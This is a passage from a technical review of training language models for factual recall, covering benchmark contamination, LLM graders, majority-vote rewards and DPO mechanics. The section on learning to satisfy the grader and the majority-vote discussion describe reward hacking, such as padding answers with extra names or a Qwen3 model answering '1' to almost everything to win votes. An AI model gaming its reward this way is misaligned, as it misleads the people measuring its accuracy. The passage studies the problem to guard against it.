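Popular facts suit training because the model has probably stored them and will sometimes produce them. Rare facts suit testing because even strong models miss many of them. The older English sets fall between these extremes, and researchers still train on them. TriviaQA contains questions written by trivia enthusiasts, Natural Questions contains real Google queries, and PopQA contains questions generated from a database, many of them about little-known people and works. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used all three, along with part of SimpleQA. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 64% of the TriviaQA questions, 30% of Natural Questions, 24% of PopQA and 5% of SimpleQA. SimpleQA was the only one of the four on which no training method helped much, probably because the model so rarely gave a correct answer to reinforce.

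Training may not need popular facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that trained a model on rare facts and tested it on common ones. The two groups also involved different relations, so a model trained on birthplaces, for example, would not be tested on birthplaces. Training still helped the model recall common facts that it had previously failed to produce. If that holds more widely, FactualBench's popularity threshold may matter less than its designers assumed, provided that the model can produce the rare facts at least occasionally.

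The threshold is also crude because it applies to the popularity of an entry, not of each fact in it. Millions of people have looked up Forrest Gump, but far fewer texts mention the character's IQ than mention Tom Hanks. The low scores on film questions may reflect this. It would be better to measure how often each fact appears in the training text, but developers rarely publish that text.

### The same fact in training and in the test

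If a fact appears in both the training and test questions, a model can gain points by memorising it. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by assigning each encyclopedia entry entirely to training or to testing, so that all three questions about Forrest Gump stay together. But the same fact can appear in more than one entry. The fact that Winston Groom wrote the novel, for example, could appear in the entries for both the film and Groom, and a split by entry could then put it in both sets.

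Such links are more common in some sets than in others. *MemToC* (2026) found that 412 of the 605 factual questions it examined belonged to clusters of related questions. In some clusters, the answer to one question was the subject of another. *MemToC* kept each cluster on one side of the split. It started from questions designed to form chains, so the proportion of linked questions in FactualBench is probably much lower.

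To check for overlap, Yang and colleagues found up to ten similar training questions for each test question by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They removed the test question if a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged that any of these training questions concerned exactly the same fact.

| Question set | Test questions before | After | Share removed |
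|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 3,300 | 8.6% |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 10,802 | 4.5% |
| PopQA | 9,011 | 8,689 | 3.6% |
| SimpleQA | 2,198 | 2,192 | 0.3% |

On Natural Questions, memorised answers alone could therefore have added up to 8.6 points. These removals came from only 10,000 training questions, so a larger training set would probably have overlapped more. A fairly small overlap could explain the 2.5 points that PKUE added to Qwen2's accuracy on FactualBench. But that run used only about one in seven of the available training questions, and the overlap would have to involve facts that Qwen2 had previously got wrong.

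Yang and colleagues count two questions as distinct if they have the same answer but different subjects, so removing shared facts can still leave shared answers. This is reasonable, since the facts are different, but training could still teach a model habitual guesses, such as "China" for the origin of any Asian food. The split by relation in the 2025 experiment is a better safeguard, because habits learned from one kind of question are less likely to help with another.

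A drop in scores after removing overlapping questions does not prove memorisation. *FlexiSLM* (2026), which describes a speech model, reports that exact matches between its training and test questions were mostly common facts, such as capitals and authors. Most systems scored lower without those questions, including systems trained on different data, probably because the removed questions were easy.

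### Scores since 2025

In late 2025, scores on SimpleQA Verified still varied widely among the leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the first results with 55.3% of questions correct, ahead of GPT-5 with 50.9%. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro had reached 72.1%. Kellogg (2025) reposted a table of Google's results in which GPT-5.1 scored 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 29.3%. Scores varied similarly on FACTS Parametric, a newer set of closed-book questions from Google. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.8% for GPT-5 and 30.6% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

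These gaps only partly reflect differences in knowledge. Such a large drop in knowledge from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would be odd, and a difference in settings or in the tendency to guess is a more natural explanation. In Haas and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% of all questions correctly, but it attempted just 35.5% of them. It was right on 54.1% of those it attempted, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%, although those questions may have been easier for it.

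The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs *SimpleQA Verified* on new models, changed its method for this reason in August 2026. It had found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. It now tells every model that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the average rate of declining has fallen from 15% to under 1%. It also withdrew its earlier scores, which are not comparable with the new ones.

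The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to the gaps between models in late 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 28 points below the maximum, and newer models have probably gained some of those points. Some of that progress may come from training on the test, since OpenAI published SimpleQA's questions and answers in 2024. Epoch AI suspects this of Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Haas and colleagues found that search makes the test nearly trivial, so a score measures recall only if the model had no tools and had not trained on the answers.

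## How the model's answers are sampled and graded

PKUE starts from eight answers to each question, which must vary enough for some to be right and others wrong but stay coherent enough to grade. Temperature, top-k and top-p control this balance. The decoder divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between the tokens' probabilities. Top-k sampling then discards all but the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens needed for their probabilities to add up to *p*. Zhang and colleagues set *k* to 50 and *p* to 0.9, with a temperature of 1.4 for Qwen2 and 1.2 for Baichuan1.

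These settings interact. Suppose Qwen2 is about to name a club in its answer, each club's name is a single token, and the probabilities are as follows.

| Club | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.4 | Temperature 1.4, after top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Marseille | 6% | 12% | 12% |
| Ajax | 2% | 5% | 0% |

At temperature 1, Milan's probability alone exceeds the limit of 0.9, so top-p sampling would remove Marseille, however many answers are sampled. At 1.4, Marseille remains a possible answer, and the chance that at least one of eight answers names it is about two in three. Yang and colleagues don't use these cut-offs in their online reinforcement learning. They sample from the whole vocabulary at temperature 1, with five answers per question on each of eight passes through the data, so even a very improbable name could appear.

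A high temperature can garble the text, because it applies to every token and not just the ones that give the answer. Asked for the English name of the bull-headed race in *World of Warcraft*, Qwen2 once answered "Trolls". It then said that African Seminoles in real life are called Tuaregs or Berbers, and put the English word "elves" in a Chinese sentence. Baichuan1 followed one of its wrong answers about the Yellow Brow King with the heading of an unrelated chapter of the novel. Answers like these usually fail the grading, so the rejected answers are probably less coherent as well as less accurate than the chosen ones.

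### Comparing strings or comparing meanings

The grader that takes the least compute is a rule that compares strings. Exact matching would fail "Marseille" if the standard answer were "Olympique de Marseille". Searching for the standard answer anywhere in the candidate is more lenient, but it would pass the Milan answer, which also mentions Marseille. A list of aliases helps with names, and *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) still grades TriviaQA answers by searching for any alias on such a list. FactualBench's standard answers are whole sentences, such as "Bamboo shoots originate from China", which a model will rarely reproduce word for word. Measuring word overlap doesn't solve this either, since "The Opium War began in 1839" shares all but one word with the standard answer.

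String matching also makes a poor reward. Yang and colleagues trained three models on Natural Questions, once with exact matching as the reward and once with a language model as the grader.

| Model | Before training | Exact-match reward | Model-graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 32.1% | 46.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% | 24.2% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 25.1% | 34.1% |

Exact matching gives no reward for a correct answer in different words, so the model gets too few rewards to learn from. The comparison somewhat favours the last column because the grader that gave the rewards for that column also marked the test.

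### PKUE's grading prompt

PKUE gives its grader instructions and five worked examples.

| Question | Standard answer | Candidate answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Wang Xiaochuan co-found the company Baichuan? | 10 April 2023 | April 2023 | Correct |
| Which poet wrote a certain lyric? | Long Yusheng | Jiang Chunlin | Incorrect |
| What are Li Bai's representative works? | Six poems | Ten poems, including four of the six | Correct |
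| What are Hattie Winston's main works? | The first season of *Castle* | Three films by Hedy Lamarr | Incorrect |
| In which battle did Wu Zhifan die? | A battle of 1645 | An apology for finding nothing | Incorrect |

The first example allows a less precise date, but leaves open whether "2023" would do, an ambiguity that SimpleQA's stricter wording rules out.

Grading the examples about Li Bai and Hattie Winston requires information beyond the standard answer. The grader is instructed to use its own knowledge too, and to accept any reasonable answer if the question has several. This makes some of the faulty questions that remain in the training set usable. It also makes grades depend less on the standard answer, so the grader may accept a wrong answer if it makes the same factual error as the model.

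None of the grader's examples shows a right answer surrounded by false detail. Zhang and colleagues intend the grader to ignore everything that does not answer the question, but the printed prompt does not include that rule. The Marseille answer, for example, names the right club but adds that the competition was then called the European Cup, though the Champions League name was introduced that season, 1992/93. The answer still passes, so training can reinforce the false remark along with the right club. This matters less when the answer is paired with the Ajax answer, which contains the same mistake.

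To find hard cases, Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's grader mark each answer ten times at a high temperature, then read the answers on which its verdicts varied most. When asked who governed Assam until 27 May 1949, the model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until 1950. When asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour, it answered 180, calculated from a rate of three per minute, while the standard answer was 200.

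Under their revised prompt, the grader must judge only the direct answer. Counts up to 50 must be exact, numbers up to about 10,000 may be off by roughly 1%, and larger ones may be off by 5%. By those margins, 180 stars would still be wrong. An answer that lists several guesses must settle on one of them or it counts as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing every plausible name. PKUE's prompt has no such rule.

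### How often the grader is wrong

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the FactualBench test, and its verdicts matched human ones 96% of the time. When it graded the same answers five times, the highest and lowest accuracy scores differed by only 0.4 points. Its grading is therefore consistent, though it could still make the same mistakes each time.

High overall agreement between a grader and human readers can also hide a high error rate among the grader's rejections. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA answers and disagreed with the grader on only two. But when they used the grader on 1,000 answers from a human checker, it marked 56 as wrong, and 15 of those, more than a quarter, were right.

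Training requires grading far more answers than testing does. Eight answers to each of 24,000 questions make 192,000 to grade, and the full training set would require grading over 1.4 million. Using GPT-4 for all of these would have been slow and expensive, so Zhang and colleagues had Qwen grade Qwen2's answers and Baichuan grade Baichuan1's. They expected these weaker models to be adequate because comparing an answer with a standard answer is easier than answering the question.

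To measure the resulting noise, they had GPT-4 regrade 20,000 of the Qwen2 pairs.

| GPT-4's verdict | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer better | 9,276 | 46.4% |
| Both answers equal | 9,983 | 49.9% |
| Rejected answer better | 741 | 3.7% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise how few pairs are reversed, but in about half of the pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong. Such a pair can only train the model to prefer one error to another or to avoid a correct answer.

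GPT-4 disagreed with Qwen on 3,853 of the 20,207 distinct answers in these pairs, or 19%. If the errors were spread evenly, about 31% of pairs would contain exactly one, but 50% do, probably because a grading error can create pairs. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, the question should yield no pairs. If the grader mistakenly marks one of them correct, that answer can be the chosen one in seven pairs in which both answers are wrong. This could happen often, since Qwen2 was either always right or always wrong on 287 of the 500 test questions it answered repeatedly before training.

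Zhang and colleagues then tested how much the noise matters. They assembled three sets of 10,000 pairs with different proportions of good pairs, and trained Qwen2 on each for five passes. They report the average change in score over six tests, in points out of 100. The tests include FactualBench and AlignBench, which covers general skills in Chinese such as writing and reasoning.

| Training set | Chosen better | Equal | Reversed | FactualBench | AlignBench | Average change |
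|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 56.3 | 66.9 | – |
| High accuracy | 9,276 | 724 | 0 | 57.3 | 69.3 | +1.22 |
| Medium accuracy | 4,630 | 5,000 | 370 | 56.8 | 70.6 | +0.55 |
| Low accuracy | 2,259 | 7,000 | 741 | 56.2 | 70.0 | +0.31 |

The medium set has almost the same proportions as the unfiltered data, so at this scale a better grader would roughly double the average change. More data can also compensate for noise, as in the main run, which achieved +2.22 with about 85,000 unfiltered pairs.

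AlignBench scores improved with all three sets, but least with the most accurate one. Excluding AlignBench, the average change over the other five tests would be about +1.0 for the high set, –0.1 for the medium set and –0.3 for the low set. It therefore seems unlikely that better use of knowledge explains the AlignBench gain in these runs. Perhaps Qwen tended to pass clear answers and fail rambling ones, so that even pairs whose answers did not differ in correctness taught the model to write more clearly. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

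### Learning to satisfy the grader

A model trained against a grader may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of answering better. This risk is greatest in online reinforcement learning, where the model can keep doing whatever earns a reward. Yang and colleagues guard against two obvious tricks in their grading prompt, which treats an answer as incorrect if it adds an extra name to the right ones or repeats the right names over and over.

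They also checked their grader, Qwen2.5-72B, against human verdicts on 200 answers, half from before training and half from after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to humans | 56 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Correct according to the grader | 45 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 0 |
| Right answers rejected | 11 | 5 |

The grader agreed with the humans on 92% of the answers, slightly more often than GPT-5 did. All its errors were rejections of correct answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model was not exploiting the grader, since that should have produced wrong answers that the grader accepted. The evidence is good but limited, because only 80 of the 200 answers were wrong. Even if the grader accepted none of those 80, it could still accept up to about 4% of wrong answers in general.

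The same figures also suggest a milder problem, that the grader overstates the gain from training. In this sample, accuracy rose by 14 points according to the grader but by only 8 according to the humans. The grader rejected a fifth of the right answers before training and about a twelfth afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that training made the answers more definite and so easier to assess. If so, part of the measured gain in recall comes from more definite phrasing, but the sample is too small to estimate how much.

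Exploitation is harder to prevent when the grader has no standard answer. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compares training on trivia questions with an answer key to training with judges that see only the question and the proposed answer. Such a judge can reward only answers it rates as correct, and the paper finds that the trained model picks up the judge's blind spots but not its knowledge.

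### Grading by majority vote

A trainer without standard answers can also grade an answer by how many of the model's samples agree with it. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sample eight answers to a problem and count how often each final answer occurs. They use one of the most frequent answers as the chosen answer and one of the least frequent as the rejected answer. If five samples gave Marseille, two Milan and one Ajax, Marseille would be chosen and Ajax rejected. They weight each pair by the difference between the two counts divided by the number of samples, which here would be (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5.

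The method assumes that several samples rarely agree on the same wrong answer. It works well in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, two rounds of training raised the accuracy of Llama-3 8B from 41.2% to 63.9%, compared with 64.3% for training with standard answers.

Prasad and colleagues used a pair only if the winning answer received at least a set share of the votes. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, they varied this minimum and checked the quality of the pairs against the standard answers. The gap in the table is the accuracy of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones.

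| Minimum vote share | Pairs | Gap | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

A higher minimum gives cleaner pairs but fewer of them, and accuracy peaked at 50%. By the same measure, the 20,000 regraded PKUE pairs have a gap of 43 points. So a weak grader with standard answers produced noisier pairs than a simple vote did on mathematics, although the vote required discarding most of the problems.

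Wei and colleagues asked each SimpleQA question 100 times and found that, for factual questions too, the more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. But when Yang and colleagues took the most common of 32 answers to each factual question, accuracy was only marginally higher than with a single greedy answer. Varying the number of votes from 8 to 64 made no meaningful difference. Voting helps little because the most common answer is usually the one that greedy decoding would have given.

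When the model favours a wrong answer, adding more votes makes the majority label less likely to be right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case of two possible answers, where the majority converges on the right answer as samples are added only if a single sample is right more than half the time. If a single sample is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine samples is right about 27% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if it is the most common.

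Online training can reinforce a wrong majority answer. Rewarding the false answer makes it more common, so it wins the next vote more easily. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities are much more frequent on harder problems. In an extreme case from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen3 model learned to answer "1" to almost every question. Its samples agreed nearly perfectly, so its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4%.

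Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why voting often works in mathematics despite its errors. Each training step adds up the changes from a large batch of problems, and less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from that problem itself, so unrelated errors largely cancel out. If each reward is flipped at random with probability *ε*, the expected step keeps its direction and shrinks to 1 − 2*ε* of its size, so a 30% error rate would leave 40% of the step. When Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share of rewards by a common rule, favouring short wrong answers over long right ones, the step no longer pointed in the right direction.

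By this reasoning, random mistakes by PKUE's grader would mainly slow training, but a systematic preference for a certain style of answer would push the model toward that style. Wilson and colleagues tested only mathematics and expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions. Factual questions are prone to such shared errors, because a model unsure of a name tends to give a famous one.

As a safeguard, *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting the winning answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. This removes weak majorities but not confident errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that the model repeats in all of 15 further samples. Such an error would pass any test based on agreement. It can also enter the training data under Prasad and colleagues' method, which draws eight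 more samples at a higher temperature (1.2 instead of 0.7) to find answers to reject. If one of these samples gives a different answer, the false answer can become the chosen one in a pair, even when the different answer is right.

If Qwen2 gives the same wrong answer almost every time, majority voting can train it toward that answer without any extra samples. Suppose the right answer is Marseille, and Qwen2 names Milan seven times and Marseille once. PKUE pairs Marseille with the wrong answers and marks it as chosen. Majority voting would choose Milan and reject Marseille, with a weight of 0.75. Qwen2 got 160 test questions wrong all eight times, and any pair from a vote on those answers would have had a false answer as the chosen one.

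## How graded answers become preference pairs and a training signal

After the grader marks the eight answers to a question, PKUE can pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. If *c* of *n* answers are correct, there are *c*(*n* − *c*) possible pairs. Three correct answers out of eight give 3 × 5 = 15 pairs, and PKUE randomly keeps eight.

| Correct answers out of eight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
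|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Pairs kept | 0 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The cap of eight pairs gives nearly every question that yields pairs the same weight. Without it, a question that the model gets right half the time would count more than twice as much as one it gets right once. Individual answers still differ in weight, because a lone correct answer is the chosen one in all seven of its pairs, and training repeats any oddity in its wording seven times.

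Questions with no correct answers or no incorrect ones drop out, and in the main Qwen2 run that was more than half of them.

| Qwen2's answers | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 7,155 | 30% |
| Always correct | 5,360 | 22% |
| Some correct, some incorrect | 11,485 | 48% |
| Total | 24,000 | 100% |

The 11,485 mixed questions gave 85,041 pairs, an average of 7.4 each. Losing the questions that Qwen2 always got right matters little. Losing the 7,155 that it never got right matters more, because some of them probably concern facts that the model has stored but didn't produce in eight samples. Baichuan1, a weaker model, yields more training material. It gave both correct and incorrect answers to 98,805 of the 177,714 questions in the full training set, or 56%, mainly because it was always right on only about 10%.

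### What the loss rewards

For each pair, DPO computes a loss, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs:

loss = −ln σ(*β* × *m*)

*m* = ln[*p*(chosen) / *p*₀(chosen)] − ln[*p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected)]

Here *p* is the probability the current model gives to a whole answer, given the question, and *p*₀ is the probability the frozen copy gives to the same answer. The margin *m* measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant *β* sets how strongly the loss responds to the margin, and PKUE uses 0.1.

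Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so *m* is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 nats (natural-log units), making it about 7.4 times as probable, and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3 nats, reducing its probability to about a twentieth of what it was. The margin is then 2 − (−3) = 5, *β* × *m* is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss falls to 0.474.

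The loss depends on how much training has changed the relative probability of the two answers, not on which is now more probable. In the earlier sampling example, Milan had a probability of 92% and Marseille 6%. If a change of 5 nats fell entirely on the club's name, it would multiply the odds of Marseille against Milan by about 148, making Marseille almost ten times as probable as Milan. If Milan had started out a million times as probable as Marseille, the same change would give the same loss of 0.474, but Milan would still be far more probable.

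Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula from reinforcement learning in which a model is trained to get a high reward without drifting far from its starting point, and *β* sets how strongly drifting is penalized. For any given set of rewards, the best model's probability for each answer is the original probability times e^(reward/*β*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives *β* ln(*p*/*p*₀) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the question, so the constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, σ of the reward difference is the probability that a judge prefers the first option. The DPO loss is therefore low when the rewards implied by the language model's probabilities predict the recorded preferences.

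Human judges disagree, which limits how large the margin should get. If 70% of judges prefer one answer, the average loss is lowest at a margin of about 8.5 nats. A correct answer to a factual question is supposed to win every time, so the loss keeps falling as *m* grows. In PKUE, short training is the main limit on the margin. The Qwen2 run makes a single pass through its pairs in batches of 128, or about 665 small steps.

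Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, as far as the model's shared parameters allow. The formula multiplies both changes by σ(−*β* × *m*), which starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.378 at a margin of 5 nats and below 0.01 at 50. If other training has moved a pair 50 nats in the wrong direction, the weight is above 0.99. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still orders badly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weight, the model could degenerate.

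When two answers begin with the same words, those words cancel out because they contribute equally to both probabilities. The training signal from the Marseille and Milan answers therefore begins where their wording first differs. There, one answer restates the question and the other already names a club, so training even on a pair from a single model affects how the model phrases answers as well as which fact it gives.

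### When both answers lose probability

Very different changes can produce the same loss.

| Change in chosen answer | Change in rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 nats | −3 nats | 5 | 0.474 |
| 0 | −5 nats | 5 | 0.474 |
| −3 nats | −8 nats | 5 | 0.474 |

In the last row, the correct answer has become 20 times less probable, yet the loss is just as low. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". Probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability that both answers lose goes to other answers. This is harmful unless those answers mean the same as the chosen one.

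Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers, to see where the probability goes. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". These figures are averages over ten prompts, taken when the preferred answer's probability was at its lowest during training.

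This happens because a model scores each token by comparing its hidden state with a vector stored for that token. Similar tokens tend to have similar vectors, so the scores of "No" and "Never" rise and fall together. To separate them, training has to push the hidden state along the small difference between their vectors, which may also raise the score of a third token, such as "Yes", whose vector happens to point in that direction.

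For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states along each answer and measure how similar the two sums are. Pairs with very similar sums cause the most displacement. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful replies. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this and worked better than adding an SFT term to keep the chosen answers probable. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports displacement on test data as well as on the training pairs and names similarity as an important factor.

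According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step should raise an answer's probability when the answer wins its comparisons more often than the model's current probabilities imply. A correct answer that always wins meets this condition. In practice, though, training on a limited set of pairs often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair.

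Displacement is a concern for PKUE because the answers in each pair come from one model answering one question, and so are often similar. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy but not the probabilities of the chosen answers, so displacement may well have occurred unnoticed. But accuracy on new questions rose, which suggests that any lost probability went mostly to other correct wordings. This is plausible when the model can already name the right club in several ways.

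### Whose answers to train on

Besides the model's own unaided answers, pairs can use the standard and wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote for FactualBench. They can also use answers that Baichuan1 gives with the encyclopedia description in view, which are generally right. Zhang and colleagues trained Baichuan1 on several combinations of these sources.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Questions | FactualBench | Average change |
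|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 48.24% | – |
| Own | Own | 98,805 | 58.29% | +4.97 |
| Dataset | Dataset | 177,714 | 49.08% | −1.40 |
| Own, with description in view | Own | 177,714 | 18.17% | −13.67 |
| Dataset | Own | 177,714 | 5.40% | −21.56 |

The run in the last row ruined the model, although preferring the answer key to the model's mistakes looks like the most natural design. The runs did not all use the same questions, because pairs of the model's own answers exist only where it gave both right and wrong ones. That can't explain the collapse, because the run with dataset answers on both sides used the same questions and chosen answers as the last row, yet finished slightly above the untrained model. The dataset-only run had fewer pairs, about 533,000 compared with 882,000, but the important difference is that its rejected answers came from the dataset instead of the model.

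A standard answer is a short, complete sentence that restates the question, such as "Bentley Motors Limited was founded in 1919." Baichuan1's own answers range from a bare name to a ramble that ends in an unrelated chapter heading. When the chosen answers are always in one style and the rejected answers always in another, the model can lower the loss on every pair by making its usual style less probable, without learning any facts. This also makes its correct answers less probable, because they are in the same style.

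Other scores from the collapsed run support this explanation. Accuracy on CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice test, dropped only from 48.85% to 46.85%, so the model still had most of its knowledge. The damage was worst on tasks that resembled the training questions. On AlignBench, the professional knowledge score fell from 5.34 to 1.77 out of 10, while the writing score fell only from 6.32 to 5.04.

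In the run with the description in view, Baichuan1 wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers, but accuracy still fell to 18.17% because a model writes differently with a text in front of it than it does from memory. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the chosen and rejected answers must come from the same distribution.

The Qwen2 experiments separate two benefits of using a model's own answers.

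| Chosen and rejected answers | FactualBench | Average change | Wins against untrained Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.27% | – | 50% |
| Qwen2's own | 58.81% | +2.22 | 58.26% |
| Baichuan1's | 58.17% | +0.45 | 39.19% |
| Dataset | 55.75% | −0.65 | 36.06% |

The last column comes from AlpacaEval, an English test of helpfulness, in which 50% means no change. Training on Baichuan1's answers improved Qwen2's factual accuracy almost as much as training on Qwen2's own answers. The 0.64-point gap is too small to mean much on 3,462 questions and single runs. But with Baichuan1's answers, Qwen2 became less helpful and most of the average gain disappeared. For recall, it seems to matter more that both answers share a style than that the style is the model's own. The wider benefits seem to depend on using the model's own answers.

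Pairs whose two answers both come from the dataset also match in style, but training on them helped neither model much. One reason may be that GPT-4 invented the wrong answers, whereas sampling collects mistakes the model actually makes. A model asked who played Forrest Gump is unlikely to name Robert De Niro, so training it to make that answer less likely has little effect.

### Separating style from fact

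If style is the problem, reference answers should work once its influence is removed. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) tried this in *Style-Debiased DPO*, using models they had first trained on documents containing new facts. To improve recall of those facts, they built pairs with a reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, the same combination that ruined Baichuan1. A judge model rated most of the rejected answers factually correct, with about two thirds correct on QuALITY, which asks questions about stories, and 85% on AToKE, which covers facts that change over time. Ordinary DPO was therefore lowering the probability of many correct answers only because of their wording.

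SD-DPO reverses the preference in style-only pairs, where the rejected answer isn't actually wrong. Factual pairs, where it is wrong, keep their normal direction. If *p* is the share of factual pairs, each reversed pair gets a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 2/3. If each pair contributes one unit of style before weighting, the total is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0, leaving only the factual difference. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

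| | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.21% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 52.77% | 73.8% |
| SD-DPO | 59.17% | 98.2% |

The comparison on QuALITY somewhat exaggerates the harm from ordinary DPO. With smaller training steps, DPO reached 56.53%, about the same as no preference training, so part of the harm came from steps that were too large. When Yamamoto and Kawahara kept only the pairs with a wrong rejected answer, leaving nothing to reverse, SD-DPO fell to 55.82%. A method that corrects only for length reached 57.32%, so length is part of the style problem but not all of it.

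After SD-DPO, the model's answers on QuALITY ran to about 200 words and gave reasons before the conclusion, while the length-corrected model wrote only the letter of its choice. Calderon and colleagues found that writing out reasoning helps models recall stored facts, so some of the gain may come from longer answers rather than from removing style.

Correct answers on the rejected side can't fully explain Baichuan1's collapse. The model gave about 1.42 million answers to the full training set, and Zhang and colleagues' SFT data contain about 489,000 correct ones. That leaves about 932,000, close to the 882,000 pairs in the collapsed run, so the rejected answers were probably ones the grader had marked wrong. Evidently, a consistent difference in style can do great damage even when the preferences are factually right.

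A preference pair can also favor the factually wrong answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a general collection of preference pairs, in which judges may prefer a confident false answer to a plain true one. In the paper's example, a polished answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is paired with the single word "Canberra". Training on such pairs with ordinary DPO increased the hallucination rate in five of seven models.

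F-DPO labels each answer as factual or not and swaps any pair in which the false answer was chosen. When the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one isn't, it also subtracts a constant, 100 in the main runs, from the margin. With a *β* of 0.1, this would raise the weight on such a pair from 0.5 to nearly 1 at the start of training and keep it high until the margin approached 100 nats. The table shows the share of answers that a judge scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

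| Training of Qwen2-7B | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 23.8% |
| DPO with swapped pairs | 17.6% |
| DPO with the subtracted constant | 15.0% |
| F-DPO, with both | 8.2% |

F-DPO had a lower rate than both the untrained model and ordinary DPO in six of the seven models. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, whose rate rose from 9.8% without training to 11.6% with F-DPO. On Gemma-2-9B, DPO with swapped pairs did slightly better than F-DPO, with 6.4% against 6.8%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so F-DPO may partly have learned to match its judgments.

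Chaduvula and colleagues also had a model insert false claims into correct answers, which gives pairs that differ mainly in their facts. These additional pairs may account for some of the improvement. PKUE does not need to swap pairs, because its grader already orders answers by correctness. Its pairs can still differ in style, because the rejected answers are probably less coherent.

### Supervised fine-tuning and mixtures

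SFT doesn't use rejected answers, so it can't learn a contrast between two styles. Zhang and colleagues compared SFT with DPO on Baichuan1, using the model's own answers for both.

| Training | Answers or pairs | FactualBench | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one correct answer per question | 115,798 | 51.33% | +1.29 |
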